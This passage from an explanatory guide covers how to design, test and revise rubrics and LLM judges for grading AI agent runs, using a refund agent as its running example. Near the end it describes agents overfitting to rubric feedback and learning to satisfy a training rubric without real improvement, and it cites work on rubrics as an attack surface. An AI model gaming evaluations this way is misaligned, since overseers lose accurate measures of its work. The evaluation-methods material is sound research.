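| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognizing completed work, but much worse at judging what was possible. People marked subgoals as impossible in 15.3% of cases, the judge in only 5.1%. More reasoning made the judge better at recognizing completion but generally worse at recognizing impossible subgoals. Wang and colleagues point out that it can be hard to tell an impossible task from one the agent hasn't yet found a way to do.

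Process scores shouldn't penalize an agent for obstacles outside its control. If the refund agent reports that the payment system is down, the rubric should tell the judge to check the system's status log rather than decide for itself whether the agent could have made the payment.

A judge can also correctly spot an error but explain it badly. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had open-weight judges look for errors in customer-service and coding runs, then had experts review the 1,131 errors the judges reported. The experts accepted both the location and the explanation in 49% of cases. In 26% the location was right but the explanation was poor, and in 25% there was no error to report. In the best result, the judge was right about the location 88% of the time and the reason 65% of the time.

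This was harder than applying a rubric, because the judges had to find errors without a list of criteria and saw only the steps up to the one they were judging. But developers use explanations to decide what to fix, so they should check the cited step before changing the agent. The experts reviewed only reported errors, so the study can't show how many the judges missed.

### What to give to a program

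Several criteria that are hard for judges are easy for a program to check. One RuVerBench criterion required the agent to read a file before editing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed a run in which the agent edited a file it had just created but never read, on the grounds that the agent already knew the contents. A program that searched for the read call would have failed the run. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a programmatic check of the end state as the cleanest evaluation signal.

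The best candidates for code are exact comparisons, counts, the order of events and rules about every tool call. Many criteria also have a part that still needs a judge, so the refund team could divide the work like this:

| Criterion | Program | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checked before account action | Compares the time of the successful check with the times of refunds and account changes | Checks whether an earlier message revealed account details |
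| Eligibility decided from policy and order record | Counts the days since delivery | Checks whether an exception in the policy applies |
| Correct refund amount | Compares the payment with the amount due | Finds out whether the agent decided to grant a refund |
| Truthful closing message | Finds the payment entry | Compares each statement with the entry |
| No needless questions | Lists the agent's messages in order | Identifies the questions and looks for earlier answers |

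This leaves the judge with fewer places to look and less arithmetic.

### One criterion per call or several

A judge can assess several criteria in one call, which costs less because it reads the transcript only once. On RuVerBench's reports, this made little consistent difference to scores, which changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points with four criteria per call.

Judging several criteria in one call reduced performance far more on coding runs. Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5.1 and Seed 2.0 Pro lost between 2 and 20 points with two criteria per call, and between 20 and 35 with five. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss to how hard it is to make several decisions when the evidence is scattered through a long transcript.

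The exact size of the loss is uncertain. GLM-5.1 scored 81 on the full set of coding pairs, so a drop of 35 points would make it worse than guessing. The sample had few failed criteria, which could exaggerate the drop. Peng and colleagues also replaced unreadable responses with random verdicts, so some of the loss may come from judges that failed to follow the longer output format.

Grouping criteria worked better in other studies. Dücker and colleagues' verifier, Gandalf, graded about half of a task's criteria in one session without a measurable loss, possibly because it could reopen files as needed. Wang and colleagues' judge labels a whole run, including hundreds of screenshots, in one request. They started with a separate call for each step and subgoal, but switched because the judge kept needing information from its earlier answers. Unlike most rubric criteria, their subgoals build on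 one another.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared judging with and without grouping on short texts, such as essays and chatbot answers. The main conclusions about the judges were the same either way, and grouping cut the cost by almost half for two of the three LLM judges.

Separate calls are therefore safer when transcripts are long and each criterion draws on different parts of them. Jang and colleagues make a separate call for each of the 1,191 criteria in their benchmark, sending the agent's full action history and screenshots each time. Grouping criteria makes sense when transcripts are short or the criteria rely on the same evidence. Most refund conversations are short, so one call for all five criteria is still a reasonable start. If some conversations run to hundreds of messages, the team should test those separately.

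### Repeated votes and second opinions

Another way to reduce errors is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a judge has probability *p* of giving the right verdict each time, the chance that a majority of three votes is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Majority voting reduces a judge's random errors but reinforces its consistent ones. If the judge gets a criterion right 80% of the time, taking the majority of three votes raises the chance of a correct verdict to about 90%. If it gets a criterion right only 30% of the time, three votes lower the chance to about 22%.

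In RuVerBench, using five votes instead of one raised the scores of five of the six judges by 0.3 to 4.3 points on coding runs, and further votes added little. The sixth, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. It was usually wrong on about a fifth of the criteria, and repeated votes made the wrong verdict almost certain on those. Three votes may be worthwhile for a judge whose verdicts often change, but voting can't correct errors on a criterion that the judge consistently misreads.

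Adding a different model seems more promising, because the leading judges mostly made different mistakes. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of 16.1% for reports and 20.6% for coding runs. But these errors weren't independent. Two judges that were each wrong on a random 8% of pairs would share only about 4% of all the errors that either made. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap in that way, their figure for reports is about four times what chance would produce.

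Rao and Callison-Burch compared three LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. When one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer on a graded criterion, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about half the time if their errors had been independent. Taking the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the best single judge.

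Some of these shared errors may reflect conventions that only the human raters knew, since the judges didn't have the raters' instructions. Most of the criteria also used graded scales, and the material was text rather than agent runs. Still, the result shows that agreement between judges doesn't prove they are right, even when they work very differently. A second judge is more useful for finding disputed verdicts to send to a person than for confirming the first judge's verdicts.

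### Changing the judge

A new judge can change an agent's score even when the agent hasn't changed. When Rosset and colleagues upgraded WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2, it became stricter. Its error rates imply that the success rate it reported on their in-house runs fell from about 48% to about 28%. A team that saw only those scores would think the agent had become much worse.

Agreement with human grades fell on the in-house set but rose on the runs graded by Browserbase's annotators, from a kappa of 0.26 to 0.31.

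*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judge upgrades more systematically, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. The judges mostly chose the better of two chatbot answers. Only two of the 18 comparisons between one model and the next showed a reliable gain, both from replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up. No judge was best on every dataset. Even the latest MiniMax release changed 14.7% of its verdicts on one dataset when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

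Yang and colleagues didn't test agent runs, and their smallest models are much weaker than the judges most teams would use. But both their results and RuVerBench's show that a judge's strengths don't transfer reliably to new material. In RuVerBench, GPT-5.4 was strict on coding runs and more lenient on reports, while Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding runs and strict on reports.

The refund team should therefore check a new judge against human grades from its own runs before using it, even if the new model does better on public benchmarks. It should also regrade any old runs it wants to compare with new ones. The judge can also change without the team knowing, because a provider may update a model without changing its name. If the provider offers a fixed version, the team should use it and record which version produced each score.

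## Testing and revising a rubric

Many of a rubric's faults only show up when people grade real runs with it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of developers writing criteria for LLM output, found "criteria drift", in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading leads them to revise the criteria. Teachers do the same when they notice common errors partway through a set of assignments and update the rubric.

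A team can plan for this by revising the rubric in a cycle:

1. Collect a varied sample of runs and set some of them aside.
2. Have at least two people and the LLM judge grade the rest independently, citing evidence for each score.
3. Compare the scores and the evidence.
4. Trace each disagreement to the criterion, the anchor, the evidence requirement or the judge.
5. Revise that part and regrade the same runs.
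6. Once few disagreements remain, test the rubric on the runs set aside.

The sample needs bad runs as well as good ones. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that tests a rubric against several attempts at the same spreadsheet task. The paper notes that uniformly strong attempts reveal almost as little as uniformly weak ones, because most criteria then get the same verdict every time. If the refund agent goes wrong in 5% of runs, a random sample of 100 contains only about five bad ones. The team can add runs from older versions, weaker models and unusual requests, but it can't then use the sample to estimate how often the agent fails.

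People should also grade before they see the judge's scores, because reading the judge's reasoning can change their grades, as it did in the Universal Verifier study. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, a guide to testing agents' answers, has people enter their grades in a view that hides the AI's grades.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

Here are five disagreements that the refund team might find:

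| What the graders recorded | Cause | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asked, "Shall I refund the blue kettle?" One person called this a needless question, the other a sensible confirmation | Criterion | State whether the agent may ask for confirmation before a refund |
| The agent refunded $86.40 as store credit. One person scored the amount 2, the other 0 | Anchor | Require the original payment method for a 2 |
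| One person put the identity check before the refund, the other after it, because the two logs use different time zones | Evidence requirement | Convert both times to the same time zone |
| Both people passed the closing message. The judge failed it for not apologizing | Judge | Tell the judge that the criterion doesn't require an apology |
| Both people passed the closing message. The judge failed it, and the payment record supports the judge | Human grades | Correct the grades and leave the rubric alone |

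The evidence that graders cite helps to explain why their scores differ. Graders who cite the same passage but give different scores probably disagree about the criterion or the anchor. If they cite different records, the evidence requirement may be unclear, or one of them may have missed something. The team should also read the evidence for some runs where the scores match, because two graders can fail the same run for unrelated reasons.

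A judge can understand a run correctly and still record the wrong verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested judges on a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Given an answer made up entirely of questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the answer failed the criterion, then marked the criterion as met. The negative wording is probably the cause, because it makes it easy to confuse "yes, it asked" with "yes, it passed". A developer who saw only the verdict might conclude instead that the judge had overlooked the questions.

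### Separating good runs from bad ones

The team should also check whether each criterion tells good runs from bad ones. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, use a simple measure of this:

discrimination = violation rate in failed runs − violation rate in successful runs

Both rates cover only the runs to which the criterion applies, and the judge doesn't know which runs succeeded. Suppose the shop's support staff, without using the rubric, have called 40 runs bad and 50 good:

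| Criterion | Violated in bad runs | Violated in good runs | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility decided from policy and order record | 24 of 40 | 2 of 50 | 0.56 |
| No needless questions | 12 of 40 | 15 of 50 | 0 |
| Identity checked before account action | 0 of 40 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

The two zeros have different explanations. Needless questions are equally common in good and bad runs, so the staff evidently don't think a needless question spoils a run. The team could keep the criterion at its low weight, since speed is part of the shop's intent. No run in the sample broke the identity-check rule. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat a constant verdict like this as a reason to look at the criterion, not as proof of a defect, because every attempt may legitimately satisfy a safety requirement.

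A rubric can also miss a difference that matters. In an invented example from Hasanbeig and colleagues, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. In one run the agent writes formulas, and in another it pastes in the numbers. A rubric that checks only whether the totals are right scores both runs the same, although only the formulas will update when the figures change. To find gaps like this, the team can show staff pairs of runs with equal scores and ask whether one is clearly better.

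### Planting violations

When real violations are rare, the team can create some. The idea comes from mutation testing, in which programmers insert faults into software to see whether their tests catch them. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) applied it to multi-agent systems, for example by silently removing a restriction on which tools an agent may call. Test suites that checked whether the task succeeded caught only about half of the permission violations.

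*Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics by planting defects in written answers. In one case, the researchers replaced a sentence about burnt seeds in a tahini recipe with a false claim that toasting removes the seeds' oils. The original rubric checked the ingredients and steps, and gave both versions 100. After the researchers' system added a criterion about factual accuracy and revised two others, the unaltered recipe still scored 100 and the altered one scored 87.5.

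For a hard fail, the team needs planted violations that should trigger it and near misses that shouldn't. The refund team could edit the records of clean runs like this:

| Hard fail | Planted violation | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refunding an unverified person | Remove the successful identity check | Remove the check, but add a log entry in which a member of staff approves the refund |
| Refunding an unverified person | Change the result of the only check to "failed" | Make the same change, but have the payment system reject the refund |
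| Announcing a refund that no record shows | Remove the payment entry and change the refund tool's result to an error | Remove the payment entry but leave the tool's result as "success" |

A planted violation can easily fail to break the rule, as the last row shows. If the team forgets to change the tool's result, the exception for a faulty tool applies and the hard fail correctly isn't triggered. A person should therefore confirm that each edited run breaks the rule. Yang and colleagues use a separate LLM to check that the defect is present and makes the answer worse.

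Catching a few planted violations isn't enough to show that a judge can reliably apply a serious rule. A judge that misses 14% of violations would still catch all 20 in a test about 5% of the time. Catching 60 out of 60 would rule out a miss rate above about 5% with about 95% confidence, but only for violations like the planted ones.

### Trace2Eval: settle the human standard first

If people and the judge disagree, the team could revise the human anchors, the judge's instructions or both. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) revises them one at a time. Its benchmark rebuilds 129 tasks from real users' sessions with coding agents, has other agents attempt them, and grades the resulting software using a rubric with 11 dimensions, each scored 0, 1 or 2. The researchers chose the dimensions after reading people's reasons for preferring one piece of software to another, and experts set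 the weights.

In the first stage, two developers independently graded the same software and wrote down their reasons. The researchers used the disagreements to revise the anchors and had the developers grade again until the researchers considered agreement high enough. A third person then read both sets of grades and reasons, inspected the software, and set the reference grades.

The second stage concerned only the judge, which started with the human rubric. Its grades didn't match the reference grades well enough, so the researchers revised its instructions over several rounds and left the dimensions, weights and reference grades unchanged. This order matters. If everything changes at once, agreement can rise simply because people's grades have moved towards the judge's.

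The judge needed more explicit thresholds because the human anchors were broad and relied on a developer's experience to tell whether a defect is serious or a design suits the project. Its instructions had to specify what evidence to inspect, how severe a defect must be for each score, and which dimension the defect belongs to. Without these details, the judge might respond to superficial cues or penalize one defect several times. For robustness, for instance, it must check what happens after the program catches an error, since catching an error and ignoring it doesn't help the user.

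The refund team could face the same problem with a pending refund. Support staff know that "your money is on its way" is a fair description, but a judge may need that written in the rubric.

The results, for 56 pieces of software, depend heavily on the measure. The judge and the reference agreed on whether a grade was zero or higher 93.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the two developers. But when the exact grade counts, kappa is much lower for the judge. In the table, "code" means that the judge reads the source code, and "running" means that it also needs evidence from running the software:

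| Dimension | Weight | Evidence | Kappa between the developers | Kappa, developers and reference | Kappa, judge and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements implemented | 22.5% | Code | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Code runs | 20% | Running | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Authentic data | 7.5% | Running | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Readability | 7.5% | Code | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Robustness | 10% | Code | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
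| Use of time and memory | 5% | Code | 0.41 | 0.63 | −0.02 |
| Repair cost | 5% | Code | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Architecture | 7.5% | Code | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Interface and interaction | 7.5% | Running | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Information presentation | 5% | Running | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Extra features | 2.5% | Code | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| **Weighted average** | | | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

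Shi and colleagues conclude that the judge can partly replace human graders. Their figures support using it to spot unusable work, but not to tell a score of 1 from a 2. On four of the five dimensions of code quality, the judge did no better than chance.

The comparison with the reference favours the developers, because the third person had read their grades. But the judge's kappa with the individual developers averaged 0.14, well below the 0.34 between the developers. The figures may also overstate the judge's agreement, because they come from the software used for calibration.

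After the first stage, the developers' agreement on readability was no better than chance, even with the revised anchors. More detailed instructions for the judge can't fix this, because the judge has no stable human standard to match. The team would do better to rewrite or drop the criterion.

### Why consensus is not validity

Human grades are expensive, so one alternative is to revise a rubric until several LLM judges agree with one another. Han and Kim tested this with five judges from three companies. An LLM split each rubric into clauses, found the ones the judges disagreed on most, and rewrote them using the disputed cases, without seeing any human grades. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of clauses chosen at random from the rest.

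| Material | Change in agreement among judges (alpha) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Chat about supplied facts (USR) | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the gain of 0.069 met the standard the researchers set in advance. It came from choosing the contested clauses to rewrite, since rewriting the control clauses had little effect on agreement among the judges. But the judges came no closer to the experts' ratings of the summaries. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more with the control rewrites, though these differences could be due to chance.

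Han and Kim explain that disagreement shows that a clause has several readings, but not which one people intended. Suppose the refund judges disagree about whether asking for confirmation is a needless question. An LLM could end the disagreement by adding a rule to the rubric that any question about a known fact is needless. The judges would then all fail an agent that confirms a $900 refund before sending it, which is the wrong verdict if the shop wants that confirmation.

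The study covers written text, not agent runs. Three of the five judges and the model that rewrote the clauses were all versions of Claude, which may have made agreement easier to reach. On HealthBench, the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items, so any effect there would have been hard to detect. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human grades or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

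### Rubrics written by people and by models

LLMs can also write rubrics or revise them from human feedback. In Microsoft's workflow, people grade each answer from 1 to 5, give reasons and mark some answers as good or bad examples. An LLM then rewrites the rubric, and the test runs again. The guide measures progress with this formula:

alignment = 100% × (1 − |AI grade − human grade| / 4)

It calls an average alignment of 75–89% good and 90% or more excellent, which is generous. If people give grades of 3, 4 and 5 equally often, a judge that gives every answer a 4 has an alignment of 83%, although its kappa is zero. The agent also answers the questions again in each repetition, so alignment can change because the answers are different.

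Transluce, a research lab, no longer recommends writing behaviour rubrics by hand for Docent, its tool for analysing agent transcripts. According to its documentation page *Rubrics and Judges*, Docent now generates "reading steps" for analysing the transcripts, which the user reviews and edits. *Rubric Refinement*, also in the Docent documentation, explains that rubrics are hard to write because people recognize behaviour such as cheating more easily than they can define it, and because LLM judges read rubrics literally and inconsistently. These are good reasons to get help with the wording, but the advice is guidance for one product, not an experimental result, and a person still has to decide which behaviour to look for.

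Experiments suggest that an LLM writes much better rubrics when it has detailed guidance and more information about the task. Hasanbeig and colleagues compared two rubrics by the same model for each of 259 spreadsheet tasks. The model wrote the first using only a short instruction, the task and the original spreadsheet. For the second, it had detailed guidance and could see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original. The judge passed 42.6% of wrong spreadsheets with the first rubric and 29.5% with the second. The second rubric did about as well before the system revised it, so the improvement came from the guidance and information.

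Revising rubrics against attempts by three different models had mixed results. The system changed 20 rubrics that had looked fine against a single attempt, and AI reviewers audited 19 of the changes. They judged that 11 improved the rubric, 4 were neutral and 4 made it worse. In 11 of the 19 tasks, the supposedly correct spreadsheet was wrong, so a rubric that conflicts with the attempts of several good models is worth rechecking. But the models can also share a mistake, and some of the harmful revisions changed the rubric to accept one.

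Asking an LLM to improve a rubric without telling it what is wrong can also make the rubric worse. Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. The first drafts did so 47.9% of the time. A general rewrite lowered this to 45.4%, while revisions aimed at planted defects raised it to 51.8%. All three figures are low, probably in part because ties count as errors.

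None of these studies compares rubrics written by a product's own experts with rubrics written by an LLM on agent runs, so they don't show which are better. Among human writers, background affects which criteria they choose. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that lay users who wrote criteria while reading outputs emphasized clarity, format and tone, and paid less attention to technical correctness. Someone on the refund team who knows the policy should therefore decide what counts as a failure. An LLM can draft the wording and suggest failures that the team overlooked, as an automated revision of the Universal Verifier's prompts did. The team should keep a change only if it improves agreement with the human reference.

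### Revising criteria as the agent improves

As an agent gets better, its old mistakes disappear and others become more important. Chen and colleagues studied this with a system that repeatedly revises an agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules around the underlying model. In each round, an LLM reads failed runs and proposes new criteria. The system drops criteria that rarely apply or don't help identify failures, and uses the ten most useful to guide the next changes to the harness.

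They compared versions of this system using Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on five kinds of task, including research, coding and mathematics. The success rates were:

| Guidance | Tasks used for the revisions | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric revised every round | 62.4% | 53.7% |
| First rubric kept throughout | 56.5% | 44.4% |
| No rubric | 57.1% | 45.8% |
| Original agent, never revised | 54.6% | 44.2% |

With a fixed rubric, the agent barely improved on new tasks. The difference between a fixed rubric and none is too small to show that the fixed one did harm, but the revised rubric led to much better results than either. On office tasks, the early criteria covered whether the agent had run the scripts it wrote. Later ones covered whether the output file existed and had the right name, which becomes the main concern only once the scripts work.

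Chen and colleagues changed the criteria they used for diagnosis but measured success with the benchmark's own fixed tests, so their work doesn't support constantly changing the rubric that decides whether an agent is ready for release. Their rules for dropping criteria would also be dangerous for a hard fail. A criterion becomes dormant if agents violate it in fewer than 5% of runs for three rounds, and the system retires it if it stays dormant for four more. The system would therefore soon retire a check for paying a stranger, even if the agent still did so in 1% of runs. The refund team can rotate the criteria it uses to look for weaknesses, but should keep its hard fails.

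### Versions and old scores

Like a new judge, a new version of the rubric can change the score of an unchanged agent. Suppose the refund team revises its rubric between March and April:

| | Rubric version 1 | Rubric version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| March agent | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| April agent | Not graded | 0.79 |

Regrading the March runs with version 2 shows that the agent improved, though it seems to have become worse if the team compares March's original score with April's. If there are too many old runs to regrade, the team can estimate the difference by regrading a random sample.

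The team should regrade the saved runs rather than have the old agent repeat the tasks, because the agent might behave differently the second time. This requires keeping the transcript and a copy of the payment record from the time of the run, since the live record may have changed, for example because a customer returned a second item. Saving more records than the current rubric needs is also worthwhile, since a new criterion may depend on them.

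Each score also needs a record of the rubric version that produced it. Docent stores the rubric's version number with every result. Microsoft's tool keeps no history when a user saves over an existing rubric, so Microsoft recommends saving early versions under new names. Developers can also automate checks on prompts and results. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of LLM judges on agent transcripts with planted faults, includes tests that detect any change to a judge's prompt and fail if the published results no longer follow from the saved verdicts.

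A rubric's version should also cover the format of the evidence given to the judge. Hasanbeig and colleagues first gave their judge spreadsheets with formulas but no calculated values. When they supplied the values without changing the rubrics' wording, the share of wrong spreadsheets that passed fell by about 16–18 percentage points for the rubrics from their system.

### Fitting the rubric to known runs

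Each revision responds to particular runs, so agreement on those runs will tend to rise even if the rubric works no better on others. At the extreme, the team could add a rule for every disputed case. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* raises the same doubt about criteria drift, where people may be discovering what they really want or merely reacting to the outputs in front of them.

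The runs set aside at the start help to distinguish the two. Similar runs should stay in the same group, because spreading ten attempts at one refund request across both groups would make the test too easy. Han and Kim kept all the summaries of each article on the same side of the split. The test set also has to be large enough. If the judge agrees with people on 36 of 40 runs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 96%. Once the team uses those runs to make another revision, it needs new ones for the next test. Microsoft advises testing with fresh data only "eventually", after several rounds on the same cases, by which time the rubric may have overfitted to them.

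A good result on new runs of the same kind may not hold for other kinds of task. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that edits to a rubric can preserve a judge's agreement with a benchmark while shifting its preferences in other domains, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts learn the shifted preferences. If the refund agent starts handling exchanges, the team should grade some of those by hand before relying on the old rubric.

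An agent can also overfit to the rubric. Shi and colleagues had agents revise their software using rubric feedback, then graded it again with the same rubric and judge. Scores rose by an average of 10 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running in Claude Code, went from 76.9 to 96.1, compared with 82.6 when it received only the original request again. Some of the improvement was real. In one case, a login service that hadn't compiled began to work. But the feedback had effectively told the agent what the judge would look for, so the new score may overstate how much better the software is for users.

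This applies even more strongly when rubric scores serve as training rewards. The team should then keep some tasks and human graders out of training. If the rubric score keeps rising while those graders see no improvement, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the rubric without getting better at refunds.
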